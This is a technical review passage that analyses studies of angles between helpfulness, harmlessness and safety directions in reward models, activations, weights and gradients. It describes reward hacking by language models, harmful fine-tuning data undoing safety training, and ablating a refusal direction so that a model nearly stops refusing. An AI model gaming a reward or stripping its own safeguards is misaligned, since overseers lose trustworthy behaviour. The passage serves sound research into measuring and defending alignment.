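Another way to study a reward model is to train a language model on its scores and see which behaviours increase. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, automate this with a method they call Obj-Disco. It uses copies of the language model saved at intervals during training and builds a list of objectives step by step:

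1. Find the prompts whose rewards the current list explains worst.
2. Give a second language model the responses to those prompts from successive copies, and ask it to describe what is changing.
3. Have a language model score responses on each proposed objective, and select the one that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. Keep this objective only if several judge models agree with its scores and it changes predictably over training.

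Chen and colleagues tested a finished list by training a new language model on the listed objectives and measuring its reward under the original reward model. The new model reached over 90 per cent of the reward that the original training had achieved. In a human study, 35.6 per cent of participants chose the new model's response from four options as the most similar to the original model's.

One case study used an open, GPT-2-based reward model designed for helpfulness. In the example that Chen and colleagues show, the trained language model became more specific and clear in its practical advice (weight 0.35 in predicting the reward), more verbose (0.27), and more permissive about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Clarity is part of HelpSteer's definition of coherence, so something close to coherence increased while safety appears to have declined. The result varied between runs, however,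 and in 20 of 34 trials Obj-Disco listed an objective that a language model judged to be misaligned.

Two behaviours can increase under the same reward even when their directions conflict. Suppose the directions for clarity and permissiveness lie 80 degrees to either side of the reward direction. A step of length 1 along the reward direction raises both by 0.17, so training on this reward would make the model clearer and more permissive. But the two directions are 160 degrees apart, so a step of length 1 toward clarity lowers permissiveness by 0.94, and training for clarity alone would make the model much less permissive. Obj-Disco finds which behaviours a reward encourages, but the angle between them requires a separate measurement.

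### Training on helpfulness, harmlessness or both

Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models to look for conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from six language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and trained each one separately on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, and both together. With three random seeds for each combination, this gave 54 reward models. They tested these models on 17 tasks about helpfulness and 8 about harmlessness.

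The specialists, models trained on a single objective, had nearly opposite preferences. On RewardBench's dangerous requests, the harmlessness specialists preferred the refusal 96 per cent of the time and the helpfulness specialists less than 1 per cent. On ordinary questions, the harmlessness specialists picked GPT-4 Turbo's better response over Alpaca 7B's only 18 per cent of the time. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF therefore seems to have taught these models to prefer unhelpful responses in general.

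This also suggests a different explanation for why the harmlessness specialists did better than the helpfulness specialists on tests where the worse response looks more helpful than it is. The harmlessness specialists may tend to score the less helpful-looking response higher, which would help them on those tests. Tanwar and Atanasova instead take the result as a sign that harmlessness training makes reward models harder to deceive.

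Retention measures how much of the specialists' performance survives joint training. It is the share of test items that the jointly trained model gets right, counting only items that at least one specialist gets right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was as high as 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and as low as 0.24 on a set designed to be misleading.

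Retention is hard to interpret when the specialists disagree so much. If one specialist always refuses and the other always answers, at least one is right on every pair, and retention equals the joint model's accuracy. The measured values are close to the joint models' average accuracies, which were about 50 per cent on helpfulness tasks and 61 per cent on harmlessness tasks. A joint model that guessed at random on RewardBench's pairs would have a retention of about 0.5.

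Joint training also had a large benefit on XSTest, which includes dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as questions containing words associated with violence. The last column below is the unweighted average of the accuracies on these two kinds of request.

| Trained on | Should refuse | Should respond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
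| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Each specialist beats the joint model on one half of the test by giving nearly the same verdict every time. Only the joint model distinguishes the two kinds of request reasonably well. Learning that distinction lowers its accuracy on each half, so the lower accuracy doesn't by itself show that the objectives interfere with each other.

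Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs gives clearer evidence of interference, and the interference may depend on model size. In the SmolLM2 family, the joint model was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the average specialist at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The three GPT-2 models showed no such trend, with gaps of 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from smallest to largest. These comparisons are approximate because each model was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. Still, the interference in SmolLM2 could result from limited capacity, since it nearly disappears in the largest model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even the largest SmolLM2 model is much smaller than Skywork and ArmoRM, which have 8 billion parameters each.

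### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons associated with each objective. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer's feed-forward part computes. They ranked neurons by average activation on the data for an objective and assigned the top 10 per cent to that objective.

The overlap between two sets of neurons is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The helpfulness and harmlessness specialists overlapped by about 50 per cent. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30 per cent, which is high because the selected neurons are concentrated in the later layers.

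Tanwar and Atanasova put the shared neurons at under 5 per cent of all neurons, which doesn't fit an overlap of 50 per cent. With two sets of 10 per cent each, that overlap means that 6.7 per cent of all neurons are in both. A share of 5 per cent would mean an overlap of only 33 per cent, close to the random level.

The random comparison also doesn't account for the specialists' shared starting point. Both were trained from the same language model, and some of its neurons are probably very active on almost any text. These neurons would appear in both sets even if they had nothing to do with helpfulness or harmlessness. Counting how many of the shared neurons are also among the most active on unrelated text would show how much of the 50 per cent overlap they explain.

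Tanwar and Atanasova next ablated selected neurons by setting their activations to zero. Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness specialists lowered accuracy by about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness specialists lowered accuracy by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised it by about 5 points on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that the neurons for one objective suppress the other.

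A simpler explanation is that ablation made the specialists less decisive. RewardBench has 17 groups of pairs, and guessing gets 50 per cent on each. Ablation moved average accuracy closer to 50 per cent in 33 of the 34 combinations of group and specialist type, and in the other, accuracy started and ended within a point of 50. For example, the harmlessness specialists' accuracy rose from 6 to 33 per cent on XSTest's harmless requests and fell from 99 to 71 per cent on the requests that should be refused. When a model is almost always wrong on a task, nearly any damage to it will improve its accuracy. The models' scores also moved closer to zero after ablation.

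In the jointly trained models, removing the shared neurons had much larger effects than removing those unique to one objective.

| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

This comparison is uneven because the groups differ in size. At an overlap of 50 per cent, there are twice as many shared neurons as neurons unique to either objective. The shared neurons clearly matter, but as with a shared subspace, their importance doesn't show whether the objectives agree. The vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) all use the same two coordinates, but the second is perpendicular to the first and the third points in the opposite direction to the first.

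Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching to test whether the objectives reinforce or conflict in the shared neurons. They copied these neurons' activations from each specialist into the joint model and recorded whether its performance rose or fell. They gave a task a score of +1 if both specialists' activations moved performance in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

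On harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. If the two specialists' activations had some effect in every case, a score of −0.50 means they had opposite effects three times out of four. This is the paper's strongest evidence of conflict inside the model. On helpfulness tasks, the average was only −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so the activations agreed about as often as they disagreed.

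The conflict therefore seems concentrated in tasks where the main decision is whether to refuse. The two specialists make opposite decisions on these tasks, and the shared neurons appear to encode those opposite preferences. The patching results are little evidence that the shared neurons conflict for helpfulness in general.

### When joint training helps

Zhang and colleagues argue that training one model on two kinds of data improves it. They train a single-score head on comparisons and a multi-objective head on ratings, and this training also changes the layers below the heads, which stayed frozen in ArmoRM.

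The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench. The comparisons come from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. The models in the first and third rows learned attributes from UltraFeedback, and the others from HelpSteer2.

| Base model and number of comparisons | Head | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Single score | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Single score | 64.2 | 71.0 |
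| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | Multi-objective | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | Multi-objective | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training also raised the single-score head's accuracy on safety pairs, from 66.2 to 81.1 per cent in the Gemma model with 40,000 comparisons, even though HelpSteer2 contains no safety ratings. Learning to predict attributes such as helpfulness and coherence evidently made the hidden states more useful for judging safety, at least in this model, but the result doesn't show which attribute was responsible.

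Part of the gain could also come from additional data, because the joint models were trained on both comparisons and ratings, while a head trained alone used only one or the other. Not every score improved. With UltraFeedback, the Mistral model's multi-objective head fell from 65.1 to 61.0 per cent on RewardBench's harder chat questions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score without giving better responses. They trained language models on the scores of different reward models and scored the responses with a separate, larger reward model. The larger model's scores rose at first and then fell when training used an ordinary single-score model, but kept rising when it used the joint model.

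To explain these gains, Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large amounts of data, joint training gives both heads a lower expected error than separate training. The proof assumes that one set of parameters, θ*, is correct for both heads. Both datasets then provide information about the same parameters, so adding the second can only make the estimate more precise. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, they would need different parameters. The proof rules this out by assumption, so it can't show that the two objectives are compatible.

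Their inequality between the two heads' scores also assumes that chosen responses tend to have higher attribute ratings than rejected ones. This is reasonable for HelpSteer2 and general preference comparisons, since annotators usually prefer correct, coherent responses. But in HH-RLHF, annotators preferred helpful responses in one part of the dataset and harmless ones in the other, and the specialists Tanwar and Atanasova trained on these parts often ranked the same two responses in opposite orders.

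The two papers are therefore compatible. Joint training seems to help when the datasets mostly agree about which response is better, and to cause interference when they disagree, particularly in small models. Neither paper varies agreement and model size separately. A future experiment could do so by training models of several sizes on pairs of datasets that disagree on a known share of responses, and measuring how much accuracy falls at each size as disagreement grows.

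## Angles between value directions in language models

Researchers estimate a language model's value directions from its activations or compare copies of the model that they have trained differently. Both approaches give an average angle of 64 to 72 degrees between helpfulness and harmlessness. It is much less clear whether safety has its own direction.

### Angles inside attention heads

Each layer's attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head outputs a short vector, which a matrix maps into the hidden state. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, looked for the heads that carry information about particular values. For each value, they gave a model questions with answers, recorded every head's output at the last token, and trained a linear probe on each head to tell good answers from bad ones. They took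 the 15 per cent of heads with the most accurate probes as that value's heads.

Many heads were on the list for more than one value. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists would have about 23 in common, but any two of the lists for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty shared 86 to 95 heads. In each shared head, Ma and colleagues computed a mean difference for each value and measured the angle between the two differences. The table gives the mean angle in degrees, the standard deviation across heads, and the number of shared heads in brackets.

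| Model | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Helpfulness and honesty | Harmlessness and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 ± 12.5 (86) | 83.5 ± 10.2 (89) | 93.8 ± 8.7 (95) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.9 ± 8.4 (50) | 83.1 ± 8.7 (53) | 94.4 ± 6.9 (60) |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.7 ± 15.0 (105) | 79.8 ± 11.7 (117) | 87.2 ± 10.4 (116) |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.1 ± 12.6 (99) | 79.0 ± 10.0 (106) | 88.6 ± 9.7 (116) |

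A head's output in these models has only 128 entries, so the angle between two random directions varies more than it would in a full hidden state. The cosine of two random vectors of this size has a standard deviation of 0.088, or about 5 degrees on either side of 90. The mean angles between harmlessness and helpfulness are 18 to 26 degrees below 90, which would be unusual for random vectors even in a single head. The mean angles between harmlessness and honesty are within 5 degrees of 90, with cosines between −0.08 and 0.05.

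The angles vary widely between heads, which the averages don't show. If the angles in Qwen3 8B are roughly normally distributed, harmlessness and helpfulness conflict in about one shared head in nine. Ma and colleagues also describe the heads where harmlessness and honesty conflict as a small subset. But the median angle in both Llama models is above 93 degrees, so more than half of the shared heads have an obtuse angle. Many of these angles are too close to 90 degrees to distinguish from chance.

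In Qwen3 4B, the attention heads that were good at detecting harmlessness tended to be good at detecting honesty too, but the directions for the two values inside those heads were nearly perpendicular.

The pattern of angles could also come from the datasets. The helpfulness direction contrasts responses rated 4 with responses rated 0 or 1 in HelpSteer2, and the harmlessness direction contrasts chosen with rejected responses in HH-RLHF. Both contrasts probably also capture differences in general quality. The honesty direction comes from TruthfulQA, which pairs each question with true and false answers, and those answers may differ much less in quality. The helpfulness and harmlessness directions would then be closer to each other than to the honesty direction even if the values were unrelated.

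A more basic problem is that the coordinates of a head's output are arbitrary, as Yao and colleagues pointed out for queries and keys, because the matrix that reads the output can undo any invertible change to it. Mapping both directions into the hidden state before measuring the angle would give a sounder comparison.

Ma and colleagues also located heads for coherence, but they don't report the angle between coherence and harmlessness. Suppressing the coherence heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut the share of responses that a judge model called coherent from 79 to 22 per cent, while suppressing equally many random heads left it at 69 per cent on average. However, the choice of heads depended heavily on which responses counted as incoherent. When the negative examples included only responses rated 0, rather than 0 or 1, the heads' accuracies correlated at only 0.24 with the original ones, compared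 with 0.81 for helpfulness, and suppressing the newly chosen heads did not reduce coherence. Few HelpSteer2 responses have very low coherence ratings, so an angle between coherence and harmlessness could also depend heavily on where researchers draw the line between coherent and incoherent.

### Preference vectors

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, looked for directions in a model's parameters. Their data, PKU-SafeRLHF, records which of two responses is more helpful and which is more harmless. They trained one copy of a model to favour the more helpful responses and another, with the labels swapped, to favour the less helpful ones. Subtracting the second copy's parameters θ from the first's gives the preference vector for helpfulness:

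φ_helpful = θ_helpful+ − θ_helpful−

They made a harmlessness vector in the same way and added both to the base model:

θ_new = θ_base + η₁ φ_helpful + η₂ φ_harmless

The coefficients η₁ and η₂ set the strength of each preference. Anyone with the vectors can change them in seconds, without more training.

To train the copies, Liang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works without a separate reward model. It minimises the Bradley-Terry loss with the score of a response y replaced by

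τ log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, π₀(y) is the probability before training, and τ is a constant. A response therefore scores highly if training has made it more likely.

The cosine between the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors was 0.38 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 in Mistral 7B, averaged over three training runs. These are angles of 67 to 70 degrees. Random vectors with 8 billion entries typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so chance alone can't explain the overlap. The resemblance to the angles inside attention heads may well be a coincidence, because the vectors belong to different spaces and come from different data.

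Much of this cosine could simply reflect how often the same response won on both criteria. Suppose each pair of responses pushes the parameters in its own direction, with all pushes equally long and perpendicular to one another. If the helpfulness and harmlessness labels agree on a share p of the pairs, the pushes coincide on those pairs and are opposite on the rest, so the cosine between the two vectors is

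p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A cosine of 0.38 would then require agreement on 69 per cent of pairs. Real training is more complicated, but comparing the cosine with the actual rate of agreement would help show how much the angle reflects the model and how much it reflects the annotators.

Training on swapped labels doesn't exactly reverse the parameter changes. Measured from the base model, the changes for more and less helpful responses had cosines between −0.50 and −0.71, and the figures for harmlessness were similar. Both kinds of training presumably also cause some common change, such as adopting the dataset's style. Subtracting one set of changes from the other removes this common part, which would otherwise make the angle between any two preferences look smaller.

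Liang and colleagues also found that adding the full vectors gave better scores than adding only the changes from training on the original labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmlessness score was 3.25 with the full vectors and 1.27 with only those changes. Some of the gain could come from the full vectors being longer. If the two opposing changes have equal length and a cosine of −0.7, the full vector, which is their difference, is about 1.8 times as long as either one.

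Subtraction can also leave mostly noise. With DPO, vectors from different training runs were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.98. Liang and colleagues repeated the procedure with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm that trains on a reward model's scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the changes from the base model had cosines of 0.87 to 0.93 between runs, but after subtraction the cosine fell to 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness. If the errors are independent, noise of this size would shrink a true cosine of 0.40 to about 0.09, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the two objectives are unrelated. The DPO result shows only that the vectors are stable when training is repeated on the same data.

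### A small trade-off, with caveats

Liang and colleagues varied both coefficients from −1 to 1 in Llama 3.1 8B and found little trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which they attribute to the vectors being partly aligned. A finer sweep, from 0.5 to 1.5, showed mild trade-offs, and increasing the harmlessness coefficient did not consistently make the model more helpful.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A positive cosine means that a small step along one vector also moves the model along the other. The step raises the other score only if that score increases along its own preference vector and the rest of the step doesn't offset that increase. The three models also have similar cosines, so comparing them can't show whether the trade-off grows as the angle widens. Both scoring models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so they may share its associations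 between helpful and harmless responses.

Adding an honesty vector to Llama 3.2 3B raised its helpfulness score from 1.39 to 2.27 and lowered its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 3.37. This is another hint that angles matter, since Ma and colleagues found that honesty was at an acute angle to helpfulness and a slightly obtuse angle to harmlessness in the same model family. The match is suggestive at best, because Liang and colleagues define honesty as admitting the limits of one's knowledge, while TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions.

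They also report that interference grows as more preferences are combined. Their measure, which compares the strongest directions in each vector, was 0.41 for two preferences, 1.08 or 1.16 for three, and 2.33 for four. The number of pairs also rises, from one to three to six, and the measure per pair stays between 0.36 and 0.41. These results therefore don't show that each new preference conflicts more with the others.

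### Several directions for safety

The angle between coherence and safety is well defined only if researchers agree on a direction for safety. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 8B has one dominant direction that governs refusals and several smaller directions, perpendicular to it, for features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. Using the dominant direction would measure the angle between coherence and refusal, which is only part of safety.

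Even refusal has several possible directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated 11 of them in Gemma 2 9B from different sets of prompts. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, for example, while others were incomplete or asked for something the model couldn't do. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

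The typical cosine may partly result from how the directions were calculated. Most were calculated by subtracting the mean hidden state of the same harmless prompts. If three sets of prompts have means at equal distances from a common centre, in perpendicular directions, subtracting one mean from the other two gives vectors with a cosine of exactly 0.5. A value near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a common refusal mechanism. But the shared subtraction wouldn't explain why the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

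Removing the safety-based direction nearly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, but the model still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete or impossible requests. Adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals in much the same way, though the style of refusal differed. Directions at quite different angles to the coherence direction could therefore have similar effects on whether the model refuses.

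A model also has to recognise a request as harmful, and the direction for this may differ from the one for refusing. *HARC* (2026) reports that, in Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the two directions peaks at around layer 12 and drops between layers 20 and 28. A coherence direction could therefore have similar angles to both at layer 12 and different ones near the end of the model.

The estimation method can matter just as much. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares several estimates of a harmful-intent direction in 12 models. The whitened mean difference was on average 9 degrees from a direction found by optimisation, but 73 degrees from another estimate based on the same two classes. If a coherence direction is 60 degrees from one estimate, its angle to a second estimate 9 degrees away must be between 51 and 69 degrees. If the second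 estimate is 73 degrees away, the angle could be anything from 13 to 133 degrees, so even the sign of its cosine is unknown.

### Looking for a safety subspace

Safety might have its own subspace even if a single direction is too narrow to capture it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tests this in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The main experiments start from the difference between a base model's weights and those of its aligned version, which developers have trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each weight matrix, the researchers found the directions that account for most of this difference. If these directions were specific to safety, they should matter for later training on harmful data but have little effect on training on harmless tasks.

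The team then trained the aligned models further, either on mathematics problems or on unsafe responses from BeaverTails, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the alignment directions. As a control, they did the same with random directions. The two sets of directions kept about the same share of the squared length of the change, but the part along the alignment directions had more effect on behaviour. The table, calculated from the reported scores, shows how much of the full effect of training remained when the team kept half of the directions.

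| Model | Mathematics, alignment directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

For example, training on unsafe responses raised Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. With only the alignment directions, the score rose to 2.61, which is 52 per cent of the full increase. Since the alignment directions also preserve more of the gain in mathematics, the team concludes that they are general learning directions that amplify useful and harmful training equally.

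The table supports the conclusion that these directions aren't exclusive to safety, but their effect looks larger for harmfulness than for mathematics. Compared with random directions, the alignment directions preserve 13 to 34 percentage points more of the increase in harmfulness and 9 to 15 points more of the gain in mathematics. The alignment directions may be partly specific to safety, or BeaverTails may resemble the conversations used in alignment training more than mathematics problems do.

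The team also trained a model on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful data, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. This reduced harmfulness, but also accuracy in mathematics. Judging by this test, a developer can't filter out the harmful part of an update without losing useful learning.

### Overlap in weights and activations

The alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look, so the team also compared updates directly. For two matrices, they took the smallest sets of directions that accounted for a chosen share of each matrix's squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold these directions as perpendicular unit vectors, and there are k₁ and k₂ of them, the mode subspace overlap (MSO) is

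MSO = (sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / min(k₁, k₂)

The MSO of two subspaces is the average squared cosine of their principal angles. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. For two random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space, the expected MSO is max(k₁, k₂)/d.

The comparison covered three weight changes: the original alignment, later training on mathematics, and later training on harmful responses. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. Alignment and harmful training never had the largest overlap in any layer of any model, although they would be expected to if safety had its own subspace, since both affect safety. In the main comparisons, mathematics and harmful training overlapped most. When the team replaced the developers' alignment with their own safety training, mathematics overlapped most with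 the safety training. A further test with DPO in Llama 3.2 1B supported these conclusions.

Part of the overlap between mathematics and harmful training could arise because both began from the aligned model. This wouldn't explain the result for safety training, which began from the base model. MSO has no sign, because principal angles have none, so reversing the alignment update to represent a harmful change made no difference to the overlap.

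The team also applied MSO to activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets: mathematics problems, harmful requests from BeaverTails, and toxic statements from ToxiGen. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics. The team takes this as evidence that harmful prompts don't use a distinct region of activation space.

This comparison could easily miss a real safety direction. MSO compares the directions with the largest activations, but harmful and harmless prompts may differ along a direction with little variation. Suppose the hidden states for both kinds of prompt spread widely over the first two coordinates, while the third is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The high-variation subspaces are identical, so their MSO is 1, but the third coordinate separates the two sets perfectly. A linear probe could therefore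 still work on sets described as "not linearly distinct".

The paper accepts that steering along a refusal direction works, but claims that such a direction is local to one model and set of prompts, and that nobody has shown it to be a stable subspace used only for safety. If so, researchers can still measure an angle between coherence and refusal, but would have to remeasure it after further training.

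### Whether safety directions converge

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines whether the parts of a model that appear responsible for safety stay the same across datasets, and also concludes that a separable safety subspace is unlikely. One reason it gives is that a model has to understand a request to recognise it as harmful, and this understanding also makes the model useful. Some overlap between safety and capability would then come from the task of recognising harmful requests.

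In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety training shifts a model's weights in the same direction across different fields. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model in a field such as medicine or law. For each of eight fields, they trained one adapter on specialist data alone and another on specialist and safety data together. The difference between the two is the safety correction for that field. Corrections for different fields were nearly perpendicular, and Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single direction could make every adapter safe. If so, the angle between coherence and safety in a medical adapter's weights would be of little use for predicting the angle in a legal adapter's.

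The near-right angles could come from noise in training rather than from each field needing its own kind of safety. Each correction is the difference between two trained adapters, so it includes any random variation between training runs, which would push the cosines toward zero. Training each adapter several times with different random seeds and averaging the results before subtracting would show whether a common safety direction emerges.

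## Conflict between objectives during training

Researchers can also compare objectives while a model is still learning, by measuring the angle between their gradients. Suppose a model has parameters θ and two losses, L₁ and L₂, which fall as the model improves. The gradient g₁ gives the rate at which L₁ changes with each parameter. A training step on the first objective changes the parameters by −ηg₁, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. To a first approximation, this step changes the second loss by

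−η (g₁·g₂)

If the dot product is positive, the step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the step raises L₂, which researchers call gradient conflict.

A gradient has one entry per trainable parameter, so it lies in parameter space rather than the space of hidden states. It depends on the current parameters and on the batch, the small set of examples used for one step, so the angle between two gradients changes throughout training, whereas the angle between two rows of a finished reward head is fixed.

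### From reward directions to gradients

A single layer shows how the two kinds of angle are related. Let the layer compute h = Wx from an input x, and let a score be w·h. The gradient of the score with respect to W is the matrix wxᵀ. For two scores computed on inputs x₁ and x₂, the cosine between the gradients is

cos(w₁, w₂) × cos(x₁, x₂)

If both scores use the same input, the gradient cosine equals the cosine of the reward directions. With different inputs, it is usually closer to zero. For example, if two reward directions are 120 degrees apart and the inputs have a cosine of 0.2, the gradient cosine is only −0.1. If the inputs have a negative cosine, the gradients have a positive cosine even though the reward directions conflict.

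Random differences between batches shrink the measured cosine further. If noise makes up 90 per cent of each gradient's squared length and is independent between the two gradients, a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as about −0.05, so objectives can conflict strongly even when the measured cosine is only slightly negative.

### Projecting out the conflict

In 2020, Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. Their method, PCGrad, removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. Let g₁ and g₂ now point in the directions that improve each objective, which leaves the cosine unchanged. When their dot product is negative, PCGrad applies the Gram-Schmidt step from earlier:

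g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁

The correction can be one-sided, which leaves g₁ intact, or symmetric, which projects each original gradient against the other.

Let the safety gradient be g₁ = (1, 0) and the task gradient be g₂ = (−2, 4), which are 117 degrees apart. Each gain below is the dot product of an update with g₁ or g₂.

| Update | Combined step | Safety gain | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|
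| Plain sum | (−1, 4) | −1 | 18 |
| Only the task gradient projected | (1, 4) | 1 | 14 |
| Both gradients projected | (0.8, 4.4) | 0.8 | 16 |

Simply adding the gradients makes safety worse because the task gradient is much longer than the safety gradient. One-sided projection restores all the progress on safety that the safety gradient would make alone, but it reduces progress on the task the most.

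These gains hold only for small steps along the combined gradient, but the optimiser may take a different step. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, point out that their version of the guarantee applies before the optimiser's update. AdamW, a common optimiser, rescales each parameter's step separately. If the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the projected task gradient is (1, −1), halving the first coordinate of the step gives (0.5, −1), whose dot product with the safety gradient is −0.5, so the two conflict again.

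### Harmful examples in fine-tuning data

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between the gradient from a customer's data and the gradient from a trusted set of safety examples.

| Share of harmful examples | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|
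| 0% | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.09 |
| 75% | −0.13 |
| 100% | −0.16 |

The steady decline is consistent with the customer's gradient being an average of harmless and harmful parts. But even entirely harmful data gives an angle of only 99 degrees. Different prompts and noisy batches could explain why directly opposed objectives look almost perpendicular.

When the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, SafeGrad uses projection to remove the component that opposes it, then adds the safety gradient. Its safety loss uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the model's answers to harmful prompts close to those of the original model. Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma 3 4B with a sentiment-classification task. With 5 to 25 per cent harmful data, an average of 4.0 per cent of responses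 were unsafe, compared with 49.4 per cent without any defence. Accuracy on the task fell from 94.3 to 93.7 per cent.

The results with 20 per cent harmful data help separate the effects of the projection and the loss.

| Method | Unsafe responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| Safety examples mixed into the training data | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| SafeGrad with ordinary training on safe answers | 11.7% | 93.7% |
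| SafeGrad with the KL loss | 4.4% | 93.5% |

The KL loss accounts for the drop from 11.7 to 4.4 per cent. The drop from 32.7 to 11.7 per cent is harder to attribute to projection alone, because SafeGrad also gives safety more weight. It uses a separate safety batch at every step, whereas mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 customer examples means that only one example in eleven is a safety example.

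Projection matters even when the cosine is −0.05, although it removes only 0.25 per cent of the squared length of the customer's gradient. In a plain sum, the customer's gradient would have to be more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient to make safety worse. This can happen early in training, because the KL loss starts with a gradient of exactly zero, when the model and its reference are identical, and the gradient stays small until the model has drifted. Projection depends only on the safety gradient's direction, so it can work while that gradient is still too short to have much effect in a sum.

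### Conflict in individual attention heads

A cosine computed over the whole model can hide conflict in parts of it. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared safety and capability gradients separately in each attention head, examining only the weights that produce the head's queries. They used 500 harmful prompts for safety and, for capability, 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

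The table sorts the heads into quarters by gradient cosine. The values are averages, converted from the study's conflict scores.

| Quarter of heads | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most conflict | −0.26 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Second | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Least conflict | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The average cosine over all heads is within 0.05 of zero in every model, although the objectives clearly conflict in a quarter of the heads and agree in another quarter. The cosines also depend on the coordinates of the queries, which are partly arbitrary.

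Cai and colleagues conclude that conflict is concentrated in a few heads, mostly in layers 10 to 25. They base this on a score that multiplies gradient conflict, (1 − cos)/2, by a measure of how much removing the head affects capability relative to safety. The second factor is an exponential, which stretches the highest scores and makes the map of conflict across heads look sparser. The angles are spread fairly evenly around zero.

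The team then trained different groups of heads on safety data and tested general capability and safety. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where higher scores are better on both measures.

| Heads trained | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| Quarter with the highest combined score | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| Quarter with the lowest combined score | 61.3 | 92.6 |
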